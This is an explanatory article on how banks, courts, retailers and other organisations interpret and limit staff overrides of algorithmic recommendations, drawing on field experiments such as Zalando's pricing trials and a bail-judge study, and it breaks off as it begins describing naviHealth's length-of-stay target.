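# How organisations respond when staff disagree with algorithmic recommendations

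## What it means for staff to disagree with an algorithm

Banks, hospitals, courts, shops and public agencies often give staff an algorithm's output on a case but leave the decision to them. The output is a recommendation because the organisation expects staff to consider it but usually gives them some power to decide otherwise. When staff disagree with it, the organisation has to decide what the disagreement means. Its response affects how they treat the next recommendation and whether anyone discovers a fault in the algorithm.

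In an invented case, a bank's credit model scores loan applicants, and the bank lends to those who score 620 or more. One applicant scores 604, so the model recommends declining the loan. The loan officer has a letter from the applicant's file in which a health insurer admits that it paid a hospital bill seven months late. Two missed payments lowered the applicant's score, and both date from those seven months. The model has no field for such a letter, but the officer considers it and approves the loan.

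The risk department may call the officer's disagreement a mistake. The bank built its model on many thousands of past loans, the officer has met a few hundred borrowers, and a score of 604 means more risk than the bank wants to carry. An operations manager may see a delay, because the officer spent forty minutes on a file that the software could have closed at once. A compliance manager may see a breach of duty, since the officer knew the lending policy and went around it, and may want to examine the officer's conduct. Someone on the modelling team may read the letter and conclude that the model lacks a fact about this applicant, and probably about others too.

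An organisation's framing of disagreement is the category in which it places it, and the four considered here are error, inefficiency, personal fault and information. The bank cannot tell which framing is right on the day of the approval, because everyone is looking at the same file and nobody knows whether the applicant will repay. But its framing affects what it does next. A bank that sees error will remind officers of the model's record, one that sees inefficiency will send them fewer applications, and one that sees personal fault will open a file on the officer. The bank will re-examine the model only if it treats the disagreement as information.

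Organisations can hold several framings at once, and advice to lenders often mixes them. BankersOnline, a US trade site for bank compliance staff, warns in an undated article that overrides "either invalidate the model or correct for a model's weakness", which combines the error and information framings. Another BankersOnline piece uses the personal-fault framing, telling auditors to look for a single loan officer who believes that he or she knows better. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, wants lenders to log the loans they approve contrary to their own policy. In an underwriting chapter still dated March 2007, the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) lists uses for the log that include holding staff accountable for following the policy and reassessing the policy itself, so the same entry can count against either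 the officer or the policy.

### Overrides and objections to the system

An override is a staff decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation in a single case. Adherence is deciding as the algorithm recommends, and the adherence rate is the share of cases in which staff do so. In lending, the FDIC's manual calls it a low-side override to approve someone who falls short of the system's criteria, and a high-side override to decline someone who meets them. It also classifies overrides by their grounds. An informational override rests on a fact that the scoring leaves out, as the loan officer's approval did. An intuitional override rests on a feeling, such as a good impression of the applicant. A policy override follows a special rule that management has made for certain applications, such as those from customers who already hold a mortgage with the bank. A policy override departs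 from the score but is hardly disagreement, since the officer is following another instruction from the same employer.

The rates depend on the denominator. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, 300 of them below the cut-off, and that officers approve 15 of the 300 and decline 20 of the other 700. The override rate is 35 in 1,000, or 3.5%, which makes the adherence rate 96.5%. The low-side rate is 15 in 300, or 5%. A manager who worries about bad loans will watch the low-side rate, because the 20 declined applications cannot become bad loans.

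Suppose the officer sees ten more files with late insurers and writes to the risk department that the model is marking down people who pay their debts. This is a system-level objection, a complaint that the algorithm, or the way the organisation uses it, is wrong across many cases. Dissent is any disagreement with an algorithm's output that staff express, whether by an override or by a system-level objection. An officer who disagrees but declines the applicant without saying so has not dissented, and the bank's records will show adherence.

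Staff override a recommendation as part of their normal work, but objecting to the system itself takes extra effort. Management researchers would class the officer's letter as employee voice, which *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (2026) defines as the discretionary expression of ideas, concerns and suggestions meant to improve how an organisation works. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, also distinguishes the two acts. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) has one item on whether an operator's task description states that he or she may override the system, and a separate item on "stop-the-line" authority, the power to halt the whole system over a suspected systemic fault without fear of reprisal.

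US bank regulators set a higher standard for criticism of a model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is not binding and does not cover generative AI, describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get something changed. A loan officer will rarely meet all three conditions. The regulators also value feedback from a model's users and questions from business managers who are surprised by its results, so the officer's letter still has a role, though a lesser one than expert review.

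The difficulty of either kind of dissent depends on default trust, the presumption that a system's output is right unless someone shows otherwise. If default trust is strong at the invented bank, the officer must prove that the insurer's letter matters, whereas if it is weak, the risk department must explain why a score of 604 should outweigh the letter. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) uses a similar phrase, "presumption of automation by default", for nearly the opposite purpose. The EDPS means that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should supervise the system as though it were deciding alone.

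### Aversion, appeals and complaints about schedules

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Dissent is an act, and either can occur without the other. An officer who follows the model in 199 files and overrides it in the next has dissented but shows little sign of aversion. Another may dislike the model intensely but follow it every time for fear of the compliance manager. Identifying aversion requires many decisions by the same person and some idea of how good the advice was. Calling every override aversion assumes, without examining the case, that the person was wrong. Because people sometimes reject advice on adequate grounds, and also over-rely on algorithms, *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) instead uses a more neutral term, "algorithm discretion", for a person's own pattern of accepting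 and rejecting recommendations.

An appeal comes from the person the decision affects, such as an applicant who asks the bank to look again or a patient who contests a refusal of treatment. Appellants are outside the organisation, have their own interest in the result, and have usually not seen the recommendation. An appeal can lead to dissent if the member of staff who reviews it decides against the model, but the two need separate channels. Appeals by affected people are a separate item in the EDPS checklist. Some reviews begin without an appeal or an objection from staff. In the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a vice president of Fifth Third Bank describes a weekly committee that looked again at every mortgage the bank had denied to a minority applicant.

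Complaints from workers who are scheduled or rated by software are harder to separate from dissent. A driver who thinks an app has rated him unfairly is in the same position as the applicant, because the output is about him and he doesn't use it to decide anything. A schedule is different because staff have to carry it out. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed a crew member at a chain who noticed that the scheduling system kept putting the same colleague on the same station. The crew member wondered whether speed explained it but had no way to check. This is both a grievance about working conditions and a system-level objection, because the crew must work by the schedule and the complaint is about a pattern across many shifts. The crew also overrode the schedule in effect, following it for a while after each inspection and then drifting back to their own arrangement.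 Complaints about algorithmic management therefore count as dissent only when staff contest an output they must work by.

### How much authority staff have to refuse

The loan officer's post determines whether they could have approved the applicant. Lee and colleagues spoke to 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management, and sorted the workers' systems by who makes the decision and who is accountable for it. They identified three roles that software plays, which they call assistant, manager and arbiter. These roles match three degrees of authority to refuse the software's recommendations.

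When an algorithm acts as an assistant, staff may reject its output. A radiologist reads the scan, looks at what the software has flagged and makes the final call; evaluating the output and sometimes rejecting it is an ordinary part of the job. When an algorithm acts as a manager, staff are expected to follow its output and must justify refusing. A recruiting director described this arrangement to the interviewers: "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." Some organisations are stricter and require a superior's approval before anyone departs from the output. Under either rule, following the recommendation needs no explanation, so refusing it takes more effort.

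When the algorithm is an arbiter, staff cannot override its decision. They can only explain it, object to the system itself, or advise the customer on how to score better next time. The bankers in the interviews worked with automated underwriting that approved or denied the loan, and they passed the result on to the customer. Some had seen cases much like the invented one, in which bankruptcy followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster, but they had little means of entering those circumstances into the software. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for this situation, in which the worker still answers for a decision the system has made.

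The scheme rests on few interviews and is not presented as complete. Each role came mostly from one line of work, so some of the differences between the radiologist's role and the banker's may reflect their fields. The scheme also applies better to individual decisions than to whole organisations. The FDIC describes lenders that set automatic ranges, where software declines everyone below one score and approves everyone above another, and people review some of the rest. If the invented bank automatically declined anyone scoring below 560, the same officer could argue for the applicant who scored 604 but would have to tell one who scored 540 that they had been declined.

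Staff's formal authority to disagree may also differ from their authority in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and its advisers had the formal power to change the result. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In those offices, the algorithm's output was formally a recommendation but close to a final decision in practice. Organisations can check for this by counting overrides, which *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, a trade article from People Managing People, describes as events, in contrast to claims of ownership. A count of zero proves little by itself, since staff may not override a model either because it is good or because they are afraid to.

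### Why organisations keep a human decision, and why they limit it

The best practical reason to keep a person in the decision is that staff may have private information, meaning facts about a case that the algorithm does not have. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) models this formally. A manager makes a decision D, such as whether to hire someone, in response to a recommendation R and private information U, which the algorithm never observes directly. The insurer's letter is an example of U. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes how college advisers similarly learn things in conversation with students that are not in the data, and choose their help accordingly.

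Organisations also want somebody who can answer for the result. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) collects policy documents, many about risk scores in US criminal justice, that treat staff's discretion to override an algorithm as a protection for people's rights. The law may also require human involvement. Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) says in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that, under EU data protection rules, this involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

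The formal model also gives a reason to limit discretion. The manager may want something different from what the algorithm's designer wants, and D reflects the manager's preferences as well as U. An organisation that lets officers act on what they know also lets them act on sympathy for an applicant or the wish for a sales bonus, and the resulting approvals look alike from the outside.

The usual reason to limit overrides is accuracy. Where a score predicts losses well, the FDIC (2024) expects lenders to use overrides "with considerable caution", and it regards a high volume of them as equivalent to having no cut-off score. Overrides also make it hard to measure how well the scoring works. The accuracy argument holds only if staff who override do worse than the score, which needs to be tested. Another reason is the time and staff that human review requires. The management writer Jurgen Appelo,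 cited by People Managing People, complains that compulsory human checkpoints slow an operation to the pace of its slowest person. Proper checking requires even more time and staff. The EDPS would have operators do no other work while they oversee a system, cap the number of cases per shift, and have more than one person independently review high-stakes decisions.

Consistent treatment is hardest to reconcile with overrides based on private information. The San Francisco Fed acknowledged that overrides can widen access to credit, but warned that a lender who uses them unevenly among similar applicants risks unlawful discrimination. BankersOnline describes a loan officer who overrides the system's denial of a 37-year-old white man he knows, or feels he knows, and asks whether he would do the same for a 64-year-old Hispanic woman with the same score. The officer need not intend any harm. People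 know more about those they already mix with, so the bank is more likely to learn facts that justify an override for some applicants than for others. In the invented case, the officer read the insurer's letter because the applicant thought to bring it. Another applicant whose insurer was just as late, but who brought no letter, would still be declined. A ban on overrides would treat the two alike by declining both.

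## Disagreement treated as error

The risk department at the invented bank argues, against the loan officer, that overrides are errors and the bank should restrict them. Its reasons are that the model predicts repayment more accurately than officers do on average, and that the bank's average results get worse when officers override it.

Field studies often find that overrides worsen results on average, but a model's greater accuracy does not guarantee that they will. Even when overrides lose money on average, some may be correct, and a general ban may not be the best remedy.

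### Why a more accurate model does not settle the matter

Whether the first premise is true depends on the model. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research, mostly American, on risk scores in criminal courts and describes the comparisons between scores and judges as mixed. In 2018 Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions by a machine-learning model and estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) studied the Public Safety Assessment, a simpler score in use in US courts, and found that it did worse than judges deciding alone, misclassifying more defendants and recommending cash bail more often than necessary. An organisation can't assume the premise holds unless it has tested its model against its own staff.

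Even when a model is more accurate than staff overall, their overrides can improve the results. Suppose a bank's model is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and an officer deciding alone would be right in 800. The officer overrides the model 50 times, correcting 30 mistakes and introducing 20, so the bank ends up right in 910 cases. Comparing the officer's and the model's accuracy across all 1,000 cases does not measure how well the officer chooses when to override.

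The first randomised field trial of a risk score in court shows how hard it is to isolate that choice. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who saw the score followed it in 70% of cases, and their error rates did not differ measurably from those of judges who decided without it. Because the trial compared judges who could override the score with judges who had no score, it does not show whether the score had no benefit or whether the overrides cancelled it out.

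### A wrong decision and a bad result

To call an override an error, the bank also needs a standard for judging it. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1,000 euros and a default costs it 9,000, so that lending is profitable on average when the chance of repayment is above 90%. The model gives applicants with a score of 604 an 88% chance, so declining them is correct based on the data it uses. The officer has read the insurer's letter and knows that applicants with such a letter repay 95% of the time, which makes approval correct and worth 500 euros on average. One in twenty of these applicants will still default, but even if this one does, the officer was right to approve the loan. Similarly, an officer who approves a friend's loan on a hunch has made a wrong decision even if the friend repays it.

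A decision judged by the facts available at the time has four possible outcomes. Staff can rightly or wrongly override a recommendation, or rightly or wrongly follow it. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, an FM Magazine article by four accounting researchers, gives figures from which all four shares can be calculated. The researchers studied a car-parts retailer that sells nearly half a million different parts, of which an average store can stock about 25,000. A model recommends which parts each store should carry, and a handful of managers may override it. In the product category studied, they did so 48% of the time. The researchers judged 53% of all decisions to be right. In 38% of decisions, the managers overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, and in about 10% they left it alone when they might have improved on it. The other two shares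 in the table are calculated by subtraction, and the total exceeds 100% because of rounding.

| Outcome | Example at the bank | Share of the retailer's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right override | Approving the applicant who has the letter | about 10% |
| Wrong override | Approving a similar applicant on a hunch | 38% |
| Right adherence | Declining a similar applicant with nothing else on file | about 43% |
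| Wrong adherence | Declining the applicant despite the letter | about 10% |

Nearly four in five of the retailer's overrides were wrong, as the risk department points out. But about one in five of the decisions to follow the model were also wrong, and reviewing only the overrides would miss all of those errors.

Organisations tend to notice mistaken overrides more than mistaken adherence. At the bank, a mistaken override can end in a default, and the file shows an override code and the officer's name. If an officer wrongly follows a recommendation to decline, the applicant may borrow from another lender and repay, and nobody at the bank hears about it. Even when the bank sees the result, it can miss the mistake. An officer may follow the model and approve an applicant who scored 650, despite knowing that the applicant has just lost their job. If that loan defaults, it looks like one of the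 few defaults the model predicted at that score, so nobody has a reason to open the file.

### Selective outcomes

The declined applicant illustrates the problem of selective outcomes, in which an organisation sees the result only of the option it chose. A bank never learns whether the people it declined would have repaid. A court can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back for trial, and a shop can't see what it would have sold at a different price.

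The gap leads to comparisons that make profitable overrides look like errors. Suppose the bank finds that 8% of the loans officers approved against the model have defaulted, compared with 4% of its other loans. Given what the bank earns on a repaid loan and loses on a default, lending is profitable as long as fewer than 10% of loans default. The overrides therefore made about 200 euros each on average, while rejecting those applicants would have earned nothing. To find out whether officers missed other good applicants, the bank would need to know what happened to the people it turned away.

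*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) shows how much a comparison between bail judges and an algorithm can depend on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The paper calculates the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm, first assuming that every jailed defendant would have behaved well, then that every one would have offended. The share could be anywhere between 0% and 98%.

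Supervisors may not learn from experience whether a machine's judgement is better than their own. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a supervisor who works with a machine on a long series of cases, such as a doctor deciding whether to order biopsies. The doctor and the machine each assess whether the patient is ill. The doctor doesn't know whether the machine is better than she is, so she weighs the two assessments according to what she currently believes about it. She orders a biopsy if the probability of illness is high enough. Only a biopsy reveals who was right, so she revises her belief about the machine only after cases in which she ordered one. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

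Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of patients are ill. A better machine detects 90% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy, while a worse one detects 80% and wrongly flags 20%. The machine is in fact the better kind, and the doctor trusts it enough to biopsy everyone it flags. Among 1,000 patients, she sees 45 correct detections and 95 false alarms. By Bayes' rule, each correct detection multiplies the odds that the machine is the better kind by 1.125 (0.9/0.8), and each false alarm halves them (0.1/0.2), so her trust collapses. The machine also correctly passes over 855 healthy patients. Each of those results would multiply the odds by 1.125, together enough to outweigh the false alarms, but she never learns that the machine was right about these patients because she biopsies only those it flags.

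Once her trust is low, the doctor relies on her own judgement and orders biopsies for some patients whom the machine has not flagged. In these cases she sees the machine's correct negatives as well as its mistakes, and her trust recovers. She starts to follow it again, the false alarms accumulate, and her trust falls. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends when the illness is rare enough. With the accuracies above, that means a rate below about 40%.

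Common conditions carry a different risk. If more than about 60% of patients are ill and the machine is the worse kind, a doctor who follows it sees mostly correct detections and never sees the patients it missed. Her trust may grow until she stops overruling it. She may instead correctly reject it, and the outcome can depend on chance in the early cases.

*Machines can make better decisions than humans*, an account of the work from ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers teach, points out that persistent overriding need not come from algorithm aversion. The doctor in the model doesn't dislike machines. She ignores the cases she didn't check, a mistake an organisation could correct by checking a sample of them. The model is theoretical and doesn't show how many real supervisors are in her position.

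### Overrides in shops and warehouses

A company can avoid selectively observed outcomes by randomly allowing some overrides and blocking others. Retailers have done this more readily than most companies, because a wrong price or an unsold part does little harm.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an early example from a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants who could override a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Their overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining products. This makes sense if the tool learns from past sales, since a new product has few of them. An article in FM Magazine reports a similar finding. Managers improved stocking decisions when they overrode the model on new parts or parts with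 volatile demand, and they were somewhat more likely to intervene in those cases even though they had no indicator of the model's accuracy.

Evidence from Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, is more favourable to the algorithm. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Saez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied seven clearance sales in which a system recommended markdowns and store managers set the prices. In a pilot, managers who followed the system increased clearance revenue by almost 6%, according to IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023). After Zara introduced the system worldwide, managers overrode it, sometimes more than half the time, and those who did so more often earned less revenue. This is a correlation, and managers with harder stock to clear may have overridden the system more often. But managers of Zara's own stores also overrode it more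 when they had more prices to set. Someone with a long list has less time to think about each item, so private information is unlikely to explain the extra overrides.

Zalando, a large online fashion retailer, has run the most direct test. Its algorithm sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. The discount takes effect unless it is overridden by a category manager, who specialises in one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear. Managers can only make a discount deeper, and they apply the same discount in every country. In two experiments, Zalando randomly allowed these overrides for some products and blocked them for others. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes both experiments. Three of the four researchers work for Zalando.

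The first experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. Zalando included only overrides that it already expected to do badly. It ranked overrides by the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's, and took the lower half. Blocking these overrides raised prices by 30%. Sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The percentage rise in profit was so large partly because the base was low, as one group of these products would otherwise have lost money on average.

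The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and this time Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group. Where managers had wanted to intervene, prices rose by about 14%, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change measurably. The researchers split the overrides by predicted quality and found that blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half appeared to increase it, but the effect was not statistically significant. The complete ban did not repeat the substantial profit gain from the first experiment, in which Zalando had blocked only the overrides with poor forecasts.

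Zalando could use its own forecasts to pick out the good overrides, even though the algorithm uses similar forecasts to set prices. Huelden and colleagues explain this by the limits Zalando places on the algorithm, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. Category managers can break those limits, so when the forecast also favours a manager's price, the override is probably correcting an over-cautious rule.

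Two weeks is a short time to judge a discount, however. Category managers often discount to avoid excess stock, and if a blocked discount leaves a warehouse full of unsold boots in March, the experiment's results don't include that loss. The results are therefore stronger evidence that good and bad overrides can be told apart than that the bad ones were as costly as the profit figure implies.

### Overrides by bail judges

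Results from outside retail also vary. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which hiring managers who overrode a recommendation often made worse hires, and a 2021 study in which doctors who departed from a guideline on irregular heartbeat mostly did so without measurable justification. They also cite a 2022 finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

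Their own study is the most careful attempt to judge overrides person by person. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention before trial. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may be bad at predicting risk, or may simply be more lenient. To separate the two, the researchers compare misconduct (failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime) under each judge and under the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they estimate how much misconduct there would have been had the court released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does but uses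 a different threshold for release will match its result exactly, while one who ranks them differently will do better or worse.

The algorithm recommends releasing just over 80% of defendants, but judges jailed some of them, so the researchers cannot directly observe the misconduct rate for the whole group if released. They estimate it by comparing judges. The court's rota assigns defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of people, and some judges release nearly everyone with a low score. For defendants below a given score, the researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of those released, fit a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The value there estimates the misconduct rate if the court released the whole group. For the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing,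 it was 13.8%.

On this measure, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although the 69% figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. Releasing every defendant would have produced an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7%, but the rate among those the judges released was 15.9%.

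The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. More accurate judges also tended to be fairer, with smaller gaps between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar defendants, so the difference seems to be how they used private information. In a survey, they said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and their decisions show that they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

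After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges also became more likely to jail unrelated low-risk defendants. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a short summary of the study, shows their release rate falling by about 12 percentage points. The better judges showed no such reaction.

The main result held up under several checks. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was at least 87% when the researchers relied less on extrapolation, and 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The account of what the better judges do is less secure. The researchers counted judges as high-skill unless the probability that they did worse than the algorithm was at least 90%, so the high-skill group may well include some who did.

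The setting also limits how far the 90% figure applies elsewhere. These judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held over a video link and lasted less than five minutes. They had some facts the algorithm lacked, but far fewer than a loan officer or a ward doctor who has spent time with the person. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that evidence on when judges' overrides improve or worsen decisions is still limited, and the good studies cover only a few scores, nearly all in the United States.

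One natural test suggests that more adherence may not help, even if overriding does this much harm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges had cut back their lenient overrides for reasons of their own, rather than singling out the bad ones.

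### Telling skill from luck

A hypothetical firm with ten staff illustrates the findings on averages and individuals. Each person makes 20 overrides. For eight of them, each override loses the firm 50 euros, and for the other two, each gains it 100 euros. The eight lose 8,000 euros in total and the two gain 4,000, so the firm is 4,000 euros worse off than it would be with no overrides. A manager who looks only at the total will see 200 overrides losing an average of 20 euros and may ban them all, which would save 4,000 euros. Banning overrides by only the eight would save 8,000, because the firm would keep the gains from the other two.

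The manager doesn't know which two are skilled, and the results of single overrides vary so much that 20 are a small sample. Suppose the result of an override has a standard deviation of 400 euros around the person's true average. Someone who loses an average of 50 euros per override then has about a 29% chance of showing a profit after 20, so two or three of the eight will look good by luck. Each of the two skilled staff has about a 13% chance of showing a loss. If the manager restricts everyone who shows a loss, the firm will on average still trust more people who lose money than people who make it. After 200 overrides each, the chance that someone who loses money shows a profit falls to about 4%, but by then the firm will have lost money on many bad overrides.

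Real organisations also can't tell from their accounts how much an override gained or lost, because they don't know what the recommendation would have earned. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical tests for replacing human decision makers with algorithms*, propose benchmarking each person's performance against machine predictions. The benchmark is fair only if staff handle comparable cases. The court's near-random rota gave the bail judges such cases. A firm could assign some cases at random or, as Zalando did, block a random share of overrides to see how the recommendations perform.

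A firm can then check whether performance lasts. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the earlier half to predict performance in the later one. Before predicting, they moved each judge's estimate towards the average, and moved it further for judges with fewer cases, so that a short lucky run counted for little. The correlation between the two halves was 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. It would have been about zero if luck alone explained the differences between judges.

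Even so, they warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show how well each one performs. The judges averaged about 600 cases each. Most employers will have fewer for each employee, so they may learn that some employees are worth trusting long before they can identify them.

Simple indicators are little help in identifying which judges override well. The quality of judges' overrides was not significantly related to how often they overrode, their years of experience or whether they had a law degree. The lack of a relation with frequency is a problem for adherence targets. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the high-skill group, but the researchers are unsure why, and this difference would be a poor reason to take discretion away from any one person.

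Sorting overrides by type of case is often more practical than sorting staff. The ten staff make 200 overrides between them, and if 60 of those concern new products, the firm can compare 60 with 140 instead of comparing ten groups of 20. Evidence from the car-parts retailers suggests it would find a difference. Zalando's ranking likewise assesses the proposed price, regardless of who proposed it. The disadvantage is that the two skilled staff would lose their discretion over established products even if they were good at pricing those too.

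### When staff and algorithm pursue different goals

All these measurements rest on the assumption that staff and algorithm have the same goal, but at Zara the goals differed. The system was designed to maximise revenue over the whole clearance sale, which could mean smaller markdowns at the start. Store managers tried to sell nearly all their stock as soon as possible. They were responding to the weekly stock reports their employer sent them, though IESE Business School treats their behaviour as a human bias.

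The pattern of overrides fits a conflict between Zara's goal of maximising revenue and its managers' goal of clearing stock. Caro and Saez de Tejada Cuenca found that managers adhered more closely when the system predicted that a product would sell out before the end of the sale. In those cases the recommended price served both goals, so managers had less reason to change it. When Zara began to show managers their revenue in a form that was easier to interpret, adherence and revenue both rose. Zara is entitled to put revenue first, but before this change its managers' markdowns were errors only by a standard that it had not made clear to them.

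Sometimes an override serves the goals of someone outside the organisation. The car-parts retailer supplies both its own shops and independent ones, and FM Magazine reports that managers overrode the model about equally often for each. For the company's shops, only 7% of the overrides removed a part that the model had recommended stocking. For independent shops the figure was 37%, in line with what the owners wanted. Managers described these owners as more careful with cash and inclined to see the model as a sales ploy. The researchers count the removals as worse decisions because the parts would probably have sold, but an owner who has to pay for the stock in advance might disagree. The researchers suggest selling on consignment, so that the owner pays only for what sells, which would remove the conflict without restricting overrides.

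Staff may also have professional aims that the algorithm leaves out. In *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025) analysed almost a million forecasting decisions at a Central European bakery chain and interviewed people who worked there. They found that bakers overruled the forecasts deliberately, partly because of what they could see, smell and touch and what they knew about local circumstances, which the system would not have considered. The bakers also acted on motives that are central to their craft but make little sense in terms of economic efficiency. When a baker expects more customers than the system predicts, the day's sales will help show whether the baker was right. But unsold bread does not prove a mistake if the baker accepted the forecast and baked extra loaves because a good bakery should not have bare shelves at four o'clock.

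Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that a judge can depart from a risk score without disputing its prediction, because a sentence may reflect retribution and deterrence as well as the risk of reoffending. Researchers on courts call this the omitted payoff problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a tentative simulation by Stevenson and Doleac, who estimated that if judges in Virginia had always followed a score's advice to divert offenders from prison, sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison and slightly more would have reoffended. Whether the judges who refused were wrong depends on how much extra reoffending is worth accepting for less imprisonment, and making the score more accurate would not resolve that question.

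The bail study is less open to the objection that people who disagree with an algorithm may be pursuing a different goal. The law in that city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the study compares decisions at equal release rates, which removes any dispute about leniency. Few employers define a goal so narrowly. Zalando's first experiment raised profit by cutting sales, so a category manager with a revenue target could fairly have called it a failure.

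A manager can often tell which kind of disagreement led to an override by asking the person whether they would still have made it if they had accepted the algorithm's prediction. The loan officer with the insurer's letter would say no, because the only reason for making the loan was that the applicant would repay. Another officer might agree that an applicant is likely to default but want to lend anyway, because the applicant runs the only shop in the village. Default rates won't change that officer's mind, so the bank will have to decide whether it wants to make such loans.

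## Disagreement treated as inefficiency

The operations manager at the invented bank has a different complaint from the risk department's. She objects that the loan officer took forty minutes to approve the applicant with the insurer's letter, though she doesn't claim that the approval was wrong.

An organisation that treats disagreement as inefficiency counts an override as a loss of time, money or consistency, whether or not the decision was right. If a loan applicant approved through an override repays, that would satisfy the risk department, but the operations manager would still count the forty minutes the override took. The money lost is often the difference between what the staff decision cost and what the recommendation would have cost. An insurer with this view would count three nursing home days beyond its algorithm's prediction as extra spending, even if the patient was entitled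 to them. Consistency suffers when two applicants with the same score get different answers, or when one person's override disrupts a plan that colleagues are following.

### Five ways to limit overrides

A manager can start by showing staff their adherence rates. The bank's software already records every score and decision, so a dashboard costs very little. If four officers have rates of 97%, 96%, 96% and 88%, the manager will probably ask the fourth for an explanation. That officer may be careless, or may handle most of the self-employed applicants, whose incomes the model predicts badly. The dashboard counts every override equally, so the manager has to open the files to find out which.

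An adherence target limits how often staff can override the model. Suppose each officer handles 100 loan applications a month and may override the model on three of them. An officer who has used all three by the 20th must decline the next applicant who brings a letter from an insurer that paid late, although the same applicant would have got the loan on the 5th. Where an algorithm recommends a number, such as a price or a length of stay, management can instead limit how far staff depart from it.

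Requiring officers to justify overrides in writing makes each override slower, though it doesn't limit how many they can make. If the note takes ten minutes, the officer loses that time, while the bank gets the average gain of 500 euros on a loan like the one in the invented case. The rule will discourage overrides based on weak hunches, but when officers are busy it will also discourage sound ones.

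A second signature adds another person's judgement, which may stop an officer from favouring a friend. It also takes up two people's time, and the branch manager who signs has usually not met the applicant. Requiring a signature for approvals below the cut-off protects the bank's money, while requiring one for every refusal would protect applicants.

The bank can also remove the override option by disabling the approval button for applicants below the cut-off. This saves all the review time and gives everyone with the same score the same answer. But the bank loses the right overrides along with the wrong ones, and its records no longer show when an officer would have decided differently.

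### The length-of-stay target at naviHealth

An unusually well-documented adherence target comes from naviHealth, a US company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital. It works for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that UnitedHealth renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the company in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. Their articles appear on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

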